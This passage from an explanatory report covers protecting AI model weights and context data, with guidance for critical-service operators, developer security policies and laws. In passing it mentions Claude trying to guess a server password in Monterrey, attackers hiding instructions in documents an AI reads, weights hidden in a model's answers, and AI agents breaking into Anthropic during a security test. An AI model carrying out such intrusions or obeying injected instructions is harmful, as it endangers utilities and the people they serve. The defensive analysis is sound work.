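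The weakness of this approach is that it leaves all the weights in readable form. An intruder who controls the server's operating system may be able to read the map, and Jain and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. They aim to make theft require a lot of resources, and they expect determined attackers to get around the software eventually. Brown and colleagues partly succeeded in undoing another method of disguising weights, which suggests that this expectation is reasonable.

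CloakLM and confidential computing complement each other because CloakLM is meant to stop attackers outside the server's own software, which must be trusted, while confidential computing is designed for servers whose operator may be dishonest. But CloakLM scrambles only the weights, so it doesn't protect prompts or documents.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Thief it stops or slows | Thief it does not stop | Does it protect context data? |
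|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing traffic | A remote intruder copying a large model | Someone who carries out a drive or steals a small model | Very little, because the files are small |
| Watermark in the weights | None directly; it may help trace a thief who shares or sells the copy | A saboteur who keeps the copy private | No |
| Checking answers for hidden data | An intruder who controls the model's server and hides weights in its answers | Someone who uses another route or also controls the checking server | Very little |
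| Encryption at rest and in transit | Someone who steals a drive or intercepts network traffic | Someone who has the keys or can read the server's memory | Yes, until a system decrypts it |
| Confidential computing | A cloud administrator, another customer or an intruder in the cloud company's software | A skilled attacker with physical access, or someone who exploits the approved program or a user's account | Yes, while the protected machine processes it |
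| Secure weight module (not yet built) | Potentially even a state with physical access to the device | Someone who distills the model or copies the weights before loading | Not by itself |
| CloakLM | Someone who copies GPU memory or taps its connection from outside the server's software | An intruder who controls the server's operating system | No |

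## How should operators of critical services protect the AI they deploy?

A utility or hospital can't do much about its AI developer's security, but it can decide what data the AI receives, which systems the AI can reach, and whether the service keeps running without it. The main official advice on these choices is the voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, published in December 2025. It covers risks besides theft, such as unreliable answers and false alarms, but most of its controls also limit what a thief could take or do.

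### Keeping sensitive data away from the model

The agencies advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, particularly models that an outside company hosts, because a thief who breaks into an AI supplier can't take a diagram that the supplier never had. This control works against every class of attacker and needs no equipment, but an assistant without the plant's drawings can't answer questions about them.

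CISA and ASD's ACSC put engineering configuration data among the types to protect first, though they don't set an exact boundary. They also tell operators to consider whether an established tool would do the job before choosing AI. For example, an ordinary search program that enforces each employee's permissions may be enough for finding a pump manual.

Some data will still reach suppliers, so the guidance recommends that the contract cover how they handle it. The operator should specify where the supplier stores the data, how the supplier encrypts it, and whether the supplier may train models on it. The operator should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and keep the right to switch AI features off. These terms reduce the number of copies a thief could find, but they don't secure the remaining copies.

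Operators may also have little bargaining power. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 696 industrial practitioners in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 58 percent of respondents would be out of operation within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, and only 10 percent could carry on indefinitely. Customers that dependent on a supplier can't easily threaten to leave over a clause about training data.

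### Letting data out without letting anyone in

A tool that predicts pump failures needs readings from the plant. Giving the tool a permanent login to the historian inside the OT network is easy, but anyone who takes over the tool then gets that login too. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the plant send data out to the AI instead, preferably through one-way transfers and a holding area that staff can audit.

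CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, gives more detail on how to build such a boundary. Zero trust means assuming an attacker has got in and checking every user, device and program, even those inside the network. The guide's measures suit an AI system as well as any other software, although it isn't about AI.

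One protection is the data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. If the server whose password Claude tried to guess in Monterrey had only received data through a diode, even the right password would not have given access to the controls. The diode has to be the only connection, because an attacker could otherwise go around it, for example through a supplier's forgotten remote login.

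A diode protects the controls and does nothing for the data, which ends up on the business network, where it is easier to steal. The agencies therefore prefer sending only the features or summaries that the AI needs. Suppose a plant has 200 sensors that each take a reading every second:

- all readings: 200 × 86,400 seconds = 17,280,000 a day;
- hourly averages: 200 × 24 hours = 4,800 a day.

Hourly averages may be enough to show that a pump is slowly wearing out, but they would be much less useful to a thief trying to train an imitation of the plant's anomaly detector.

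Some people still need to get into the control network from outside, and CISA recommends several ways to limit what a thief could do with their access:

- Separate accounts for IT and OT, so that a stolen office password doesn't work in the plant. In the SANS survey, compromised credentials shared between the two tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident, at 31 percent each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).
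- A jump host, which is a single, closely monitored computer that all remote users must go through, with a second proof of identity.
- Just-in-time access, which opens a connection only when someone needs it. A supplier with a two-hour maintenance window each week has access for about 1 percent of the time (2 ÷ 168 hours).
- A vault that stores passwords and changes them regularly.

A thief who controls a contractor's laptop could wait for the maintenance window. A speaker in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* therefore advises operators to assume that the laptop is already compromised. An intermediary should enter the password without showing it to the contractor, record the session, and let staff end it immediately.

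These restrictions could be dangerous if they kept an engineer out during an emergency. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests special temporary accounts with detailed logging.

### Recording what leaves

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log connections to their AI systems and track outgoing data by the machine and account that sent it. They also recommend using software to check prompts and answers for sensitive material, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs.

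A log that records only how much data left a utility's network is of little use, because 60 megabytes sent at three in the morning could be a software update. If the log also shows that the assistant's server sent the data under the account of a technician who is on holiday, staff know which account to lock and which machine to inspect. But if the assistant works through the technicians' own accounts, investigators can't tell whether a technician, the assistant or a thief asked for a document.

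For files as small as diagrams, the destination of outgoing traffic is a better clue to theft than its volume. An assistant's server normally communicates with a handful of known addresses, so the firewall can block all others and report any attempt to reach them.

The amount of text an AI system processes, measured in tokens, can be another clue to theft. In October 2026 CISA and four allied agencies noted that unusual spikes in token use may signal exfiltration, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026). Watching for spikes would help against a thief who gets the assistant to read out hundreds of documents, but not against one who copies the search index directly, because that uses no tokens.

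### Keeping people in control

The December 2025 guidance advises against letting AI actively control OT without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Accuracy is one reason, but following this advice also limits misuse. If the AI can only recommend opening a valve, an attacker who steals its key or hides instructions in a document it reads still needs an operator to approve the recommendation.

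The operator needs independent evidence to check the recommendation against. CyberScoop gives the example of a model that reports an unusual compressor temperature. Staff should compare the report with readings taken on the plant floor before acting on it. Their approval is a much weaker safeguard if their only evidence is another screen fed by the same compromised data.

AI agents need tighter limits because they can act through other software. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, published on 1 May, CISA (2026) and its partners warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems and recommend starting with low-risk tasks, according to TechInformed.

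Operators also need a way to go back to ordinary automation or manual control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise them to set thresholds at which a process stops using AI, and to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. A fallback also matters after a theft, because a utility that can't run without its AI may hesitate to disconnect it while an intruder is still inside.

Many operators don't know how long they could manage by hand. Every security chief who answered the SANS survey expected the plant to keep running, at least temporarily, if attackers compromised the whole office network. Among practitioners, only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent didn't know. The longest shutdown anyone reported lasted a year. The sample of security chiefs was smaller, and both groups were judging their own readiness, but the practitioners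 would be the ones working the controls.

Practising recovery seems to help operators. Help Net Security reports that 46 percent of organisations that test their recovery plans every year and include industrial systems in those plans expect to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. Testing may not explain the difference, because well-funded organisations may be better at both testing and recovery.

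### When the operator holds the weights

An operator that runs a model itself also has to protect the weights. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, by NSA (2024) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It explicitly excludes those using an AI service run by another company, so it is of little use to a hospital with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

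The agencies recommend encrypting the weights, storing them in an isolated part of the network, and keeping the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to prevent keys from being copied. Access should require two people, and the operator should switch off hardware connections that the server doesn't need. These measures make the weights harder to expose through one dishonest employee or one stolen password.

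The agencies also recommend that the model's programming interface return only the data needed for the task. A water company's anomaly detector, for example, could return only "alarm" or "no alarm" rather than the exact error, so an intruder would learn much less from each attempt to fool it. The agencies also suggest monitoring for frequent or repetitive inputs, which could reveal such repeated attempts.

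An attacker could also alter the model so that it ignores a certain fault. The NSA therefore advises operators to keep a protected copy of each release and its hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the model in use produces a different hash, the file has changed, and the operator can go back to the protected copy.

### Vendor cloud, private cloud or on site?

| Where the model runs | Who could steal prompts and documents | Who could steal the weights | Who does most of the security work |
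|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor cloud: the supplier's model on the supplier's servers | An intruder or insider at the supplier or its subcontractors; anyone with a stolen customer account | An intruder or insider at the supplier | The supplier, though the operator manages its own accounts |
| Private cloud: a model the operator controls on rented servers | An intruder in the operator's cloud account; possibly the cloud company's staff | The same people | Both |
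| On site: a model on the operator's own servers | An intruder in the operator's network; an employee; a burglar | The same people | The operator |

Confidential computing can reduce the risk from the cloud company's staff in the first two arrangements.

An on-site model keeps documents away from outside suppliers, but it isn't necessarily safer. Volt Typhoon found diagrams on a victim's own file server. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share of SANS survey respondents who had intellectual property stolen rose from 6 to 31 percent in a year, but doesn't specify how much of this was engineering data. A large cloud provider probably has far more security staff than a town's waterworks, but a break-in at the provider can expose many customers at once.

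How closely an operator needs to guard on-site weights depends on the model it chooses. An unaltered open-weight model has no secrets to steal, so the operator only needs to prevent tampering. A model trained on the operator's own manuals or readings may contain some of that material, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

A copy of a closed frontier model would be the hardest for a utility to justify holding. Foreign intelligence services want the weights, and the utility would probably defend them much less well than the developer does. RAND's warning about a second, less secure copy of the weights applies here.

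### A safer assistant for Alder Valley

The assistant at the fictional Alder Valley Water originally held almost everything a saboteur would want to know about the plant, plus a key to the work-order system. The design below is one reasonable alternative for a utility with few IT staff. The retention periods are judgements rather than official figures.

| Decision | New design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
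| What it holds | Manufacturers' manuals, routine repair instructions, a parts list, recent work orders and 90 days of hourly averages | These cover most repair questions |
| What it doesn't hold | Piping and network diagrams, control programs, alarm limits, shutdown conditions and emergency procedures | They would help an attacker most, and several are hard to change |
| Where it runs | A small open-weight model on a server in the business network | Documents stay with the utility, and the weights aren't secret |
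| What it can reach | Its own search index and a form for draft work orders | A technician submits each order, and there is no route into the control network |
| Its key | Permission to create drafts only, with a new key every day | A stolen key does little and soon expires |
| How long records last | Text of conversations for 30 days; a log of who opened what for two years | Old conversations can expose secrets, while investigators need old access records |

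Suppose a technician has to repair a pump. The assistant explains the repair and gives the number of the relevant drawing, which the technician opens in the document store with a personal login. This takes about a minute longer than having the assistant display the drawing, but a thief who copies the assistant's index gets only a list of drawing numbers. The emergency procedures are in the document store and on paper, so staff can still read them if the computers fail.

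A small model should be good enough for this job. With 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the weights take up 15 GB, so they fit on one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. In their advice on token use, the allied agencies suggest smaller or locally run models for simpler tasks.

The two retention periods balance auditing against secrecy. Cursor's stolen session records were mostly about a year old, and some still contained working credentials, which is a reason to delete text quickly. But the intruders at Littleton's utility went unnoticed for most of a year, so a log covering only the last 90 days would not have shown how they got in. A log of accounts, times and document names reveals much less than full conversations, so Alder Valley can keep it longer. It should store that log separately, where the assistant's server can't change it.

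If nobody at Alder Valley has time to maintain the server, the utility would be better off with a hosted service. It should then use the service only for manuals and general questions, and not give it the plant's readings or work orders.

### What to change first after a leak

Suppose Alder Valley discovers that somebody has copied the assistant's index and its stored conversations. The order of work should depend on how soon the thief could use each item:

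1. **Within minutes**, disconnect the assistant and cancel its key. NSA recommends having a way to cut all incoming connections to an AI system in a major incident. CISA advises naming in advance the people who may isolate a system, so that nobody has to look for a manager at night.
2. **On the same day**, save the logs before they expire and work out what the thief took. Search the stolen conversations for passwords and replace every one, including those for systems that seem unrelated.
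3. **Within days**, look for signs that the intruder moved towards the control network, and compare the controllers' programs with trusted backups.
4. **Over the following weeks**, change what the utility can change, such as remote access routes and any procedures the conversations described.
5. **Over months**, make up for what it can't change. If a conversation revealed that a tank depends on two level sensors, the utility could add a third or fit a mechanical overflow.

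The pumps can keep running through most of this because nothing in the plant depends on the assistant. CISA suggests that a compromised safety network may justify a shutdown, since lost production is better than an accident, but a compromised workstation disconnected from the plant may not.

A leak at a supplier is harder to handle because the operator has to wait for information. Notion got a confirmed list of its losses 15 days after the second Fireworks breach. A utility in that position should assume the thief has everything the supplier held and replace its keys on the first day.

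### Scarce staff, old equipment and lost defences

Few operators have enough people to do all this. In the SANS survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. CyberScoop notes that many power and water operators are already losing skilled workers to retirement. Two-person control of the weights is an awkward requirement for a utility with one IT employee, although a manager could serve as the second person.

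A third of SANS respondents are deploying AI or automation to cope with the shortage. But CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails. A utility that automates a job and stops practising it may save money for years before discovering that its staff can no longer do the job by hand.

CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a Georgetown University workshop, found that operators' resources strongly affect how well they can manage AI risks, and it recommends more help for those with fewer resources. Until then, a small operator should probably begin with the basics. The NSA's list of these includes an inventory of the network, a second proof of identity at login and prompt software updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). One expert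 quoted by MeriTalk points out that an hour-long discussion of how staff would handle an attack costs very little.

Industrial equipment can stay in use for decades, and much of it can't support modern security. Old controllers may keep almost no logs, and CISA warns that an ordinary network scan can knock some of them offline. Software that automatically blocks suspicious activity might interrupt the water supply. Operators therefore usually put the protection around the old device, for example with a jump host and passive monitoring. CISA also considers it generally more important to sign commands, which proves who sent them, than to encrypt them. Newer equipment would solve more of the problem, but a utility may have to wait for the next planned replacement.

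A more fundamental objection to keeping AI out of the plant is that operators lose its help in detecting attackers. In November 2026 OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* called on the US government to enable AI-based defences in OT, after discussions with nearly 70 people from industry, government and the security community. In August, more than 100 companies had published an open letter asking for operators to have wider access to defensive models. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) adds that operators need trained people to use these models.

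Operators need better detection. Those in the SANS survey caught 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Specialised industrial detection systems caught more incidents than any other method, but 43 percent of respondents said budget was the main barrier to expanding them.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that operators should be able to see what is happening in their industrial networks before they add AI. He says that adoption is moving faster than monitoring. Dragos sells monitoring, but the order he proposes makes sense, because a detection model can't find intruders in data that nobody collects.

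The strictest limits in the official guidance apply to AI that controls equipment, so operators can still use AI for defense. A detection model can run inside the plant on a copy of the network traffic, without being able to send commands. It then has access to the detailed readings that hourly averages omit, and the data stays on site. Alder Valley could reasonably install such a detector while keeping its maintenance assistant out of the control network, provided somebody is available to respond to the alarms.

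## Who must protect weights and context data, and do they?

Developers have promised to protect their weights, mostly in their own policies, and laws in the European Union and California now give some of those promises legal force. Operators of critical services also have security duties, but these focus on interrupted services and personal data, so a thief might copy a plant's documents without anyone having to report it.

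### What the developers promise

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy in which a company promises certain safety and security measures if its models reach certain levels of ability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

| Company and version | Ability that triggers protection | Protection for the weights | Attackers it is meant to stop |
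|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | At least the company's existing "ASL-3" controls | Most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A list of security controls; at "Critical", no further development until OpenAI has specified stronger ones | Left to the company's own threat assessment |
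| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks; speeding up or automating AI research | SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Capable professionals at SL2, most state operations at SL4 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Substantial help with certain catastrophes, such as an automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network | Access for a small team, with protection against hacking | No particular class |

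The dates matter because companies can change these terms at any time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the company's fourth revision in just over three months.

Anthropic is the only one of the four without a threshold for cyber ability, the trigger most relevant to sabotage. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that might themselves carry out sabotage. Anthropic already applies ASL-3 to its most powerful models because of their knowledge of weapons, so the missing cyber threshold matters less in practice. Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold but recommends only SL2 for it. SL2 is not meant to stop a criminal group, which makes it a low bar for a model that could help somebody attack a hospital.

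AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's standard and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). That month, it also narrowed the security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover an engineer bribed by a foreign government, although RAND's SL3 is specifically meant to stop insiders.

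Such an engineer would still face obstacles. The controls Anthropic planned in 2024 include requiring several people to approve any temporary access to the weights, using fake weights to detect intruders, and regularly sweeping its offices for listening devices.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if its security was inadequate. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment.

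It also moved SL4 into its recommendations for the whole industry. The current version says security at about that level would probably be necessary once a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. For its own models, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, research much stronger security, and regularly publish reports on the risks.

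Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. The company found it hard to tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, the US government had been slow to act, and one company might not be able to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

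Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's policy change but came to accept it. They note that the old policy already let the company lower its protections if competitors didn't match them. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive measures. Anthropic also did not weaken any protection already in place. Williams and Freund still worry that the company now sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

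The new version also removed references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had only been under assessment, so the change removed no formal threshold. The timing was still odd, since two months later Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber abilities.

### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A non-binding introductory passage, which helps courts interpret the law, mentions "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later.

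The Act doesn't define "adequate". The security chapter of its Code of Practice asks each developer to decide which attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and insiders, and to protect its unreleased weights accordingly. The chapter exempts models less capable than one anyone can download. Developers have five days to report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to Meta.

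California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply while promising little. But a developer that breaks its published promises risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

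The weakest part of SB 53, for this purpose, is its reporting rule. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied a frontier model and the developer found out the next day, this rule would not yet require a report. Officials might hear nothing until after an attack, and then only if somebody could trace it to the stolen copy.

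Anthropic itself favours a stricter rule. Its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June 2026, counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt (Anthropic, 2026). That would give a government time to warn operators.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report theft of weights if the theft showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

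Some company promises remain voluntary under these laws. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, so a change to the policy need not affect the framework.

### What binds operators

The EU's NIS2 directive covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. They must manage cyber risks, including risks from their suppliers, and send an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

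The theft of plant diagrams is an incident under NIS2, because the definition includes a loss of confidentiality. But the reporting duty applies only if the incident has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A utility whose AI assistant's index was stolen could argue that it need not report the theft because no equipment has stopped, or that it must because a thief who knows the plant's shutdown conditions may be better able to stop a pump.

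US rules vary by sector. The standards for the high-voltage grid come closest to regulating context data, because they require operators to protect information that could help someone attack the grid's control systems, even when a cloud company stores it. The same rule would apply to an AI assistant that held network diagrams of those systems. The standards often don't cover small local electricity companies. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people have a much lighter duty, which is to assess their cyber risks and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. Federal health privacy rules require hospitals to protect patients' records, but don't cover drawings of the oxygen supply.

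A 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, is meant to make many operators report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's final rule is in force. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover some intrusions that came through a cloud or data-hosting supplier. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the theft of documents held only by the supplier.

Neither set of rules may therefore cover stolen prompts and document indexes. Suppose the fictional Alder Valley Water used a hosted assistant, and a thief copied its conversations and index from the supplier without disrupting the town's water supply. The thief didn't touch the model's weights, so the parts of SB 53 about weights would not apply. If the documents contained no personal data, the usual data breach laws probably wouldn't apply either. Alder Valley might learn of the theft only if its contract required the supplier to report it,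 so the contract terms that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend are more important than they look.

### Orders about who may use a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced AI, citing national security. Constantin (2026) describes the effects in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, based partly on reporting by Bloomberg. Anthropic disabled a less powerful version of Mythos that it had released more widely. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview kept that access, including Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

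Constantin notes that the export rule, not the merit of each organisation's work, determined who kept the model. This was awkward for critical services, because Dragos, which protects industrial sites, usefully kept access, but ENISA, which supports the defence of European ones, lost it. An order about customers' nationality also doesn't stop a thief, who doesn't need an account.

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

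China is also considering controls. Besides the proposed export ban on AI that could attack critical infrastructure, Ding and Anderson report that the draft could restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Like the American order, this would limit who can obtain a model openly.

### How secure are the companies in practice?

The most direct public estimate of developers' security is almost 18 months old. In a talk published on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) judged that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and knows the companies' security work well, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had published such ratings. She also said that researchers sometimes still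 kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

Anthropic gives a more recent account of its progress in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, where it describes its weights as highly protected against most attackers. The company says it has built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this would slow people down, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It says it has also built a tool that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights, an idea related to the one Rinberg and colleagues tested.

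The roadmap also shows how tight the schedule is. Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, the point at which its own recommendations call for something like SL4. But it has given itself until July 2027 for a broad programme of security improvements, and in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. (It did finish the prototype, after moving the deadline from May to September.)

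OpenAI's former and current staff have been more critical of their company. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Their main complaints were:

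- OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.
- Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, a workplace messaging service.
- It didn't regularly review the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It also said the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. According to one source, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

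The sources are anonymous and describe some practices that OpenAI has since changed. But an outside test supports the complaint about the repository. In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared code. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that this took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 of AI use. That is well within the budget of RAND's OC2, though OC2 assumes one person rather than three.

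Anthropic had a similar experience in October. People at Cathedral, a security start-up, tried to break in for a few days and failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. According to the Indian Express, Cathedral also said it had access to channels where Anthropic staff discussed sensitive details of models.

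Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It says Cathedral didn't reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so it benefits from an alarming result. But Infobae reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

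Neither test reached any weights or showed how hard that would be. The tests are better evidence of how hard it is to reach the ideas and plans that people discuss on Slack, and any internal documents there. The newsletter thezvi points out that both companies rely mainly on Slack and says nobody has had time to find something better.

An independent audit would be stronger evidence than these tests, but no frontier developer appears to have published one showing which RAND level its weight protection meets. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but under that policy the review does not assess outcomes. Outside experts must examine a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They must also examine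 one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review, though that review may stay private. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required outside review. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists regular third-party security audits among its controls, but such audits do not necessarily lead to published results.

Anthropic has also promised to give embedded outside evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. The evaluators could help with this if their work includes security.

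### The dispute over speed and security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. There are serious arguments for the priorities he described. Anthropic argues against pausing alone because a developer that falls behind may lose its influence over how the industry handles risk. Researchers are used to sharing ideas, and both OpenAI and Anthropic believe an open culture attracts staff and leads to discoveries. Delays could also complicate the two companies' plans to go public.

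Even Thiergart, who wants much stronger security, argues that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She adds that government clearances take too long and that AI companies employ many foreign researchers they can't replace.

The opposing argument is that speed is worth little if somebody can steal the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the point in 2023 with an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, strict security would cost it two of those months, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If *p* is the chance of theft without strict security, the developer's expected lead is:

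- without strict security: 6 × (1 − *p*) months;
- with security that always works: 4 months;
- with security that halves the chance of theft: 4 × (1 − *p*/2) months.

With these invented numbers, security that always prevents theft is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above one in three, and security that only halves the chance is worthwhile if the chance would otherwise be above one in two. Sensible people disagree about this because they differ on how likely theft is, how well the protection works and how much it slows research.

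The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone but the developer. If a thief used a stolen model to attack a water plant, the town would suffer much of the harm, while the developer would have kept the two months it saved. A company that weighs only its own interests will therefore tend to spend too little on security, even if it judges the chance of theft correctly. This is the best argument for legal minimum standards, which would also weaken the excuse that competitors aren't paying for the same protection.

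Some people on both sides could support such rules. Anthropic says outside bodies should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and Williams and Freund think the company's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation. Thiergart instead suggests rewarding companies that reach a certain security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. These rewards might appeal to a developer in a hurry, since power shortages and slow building permits also cause delays.
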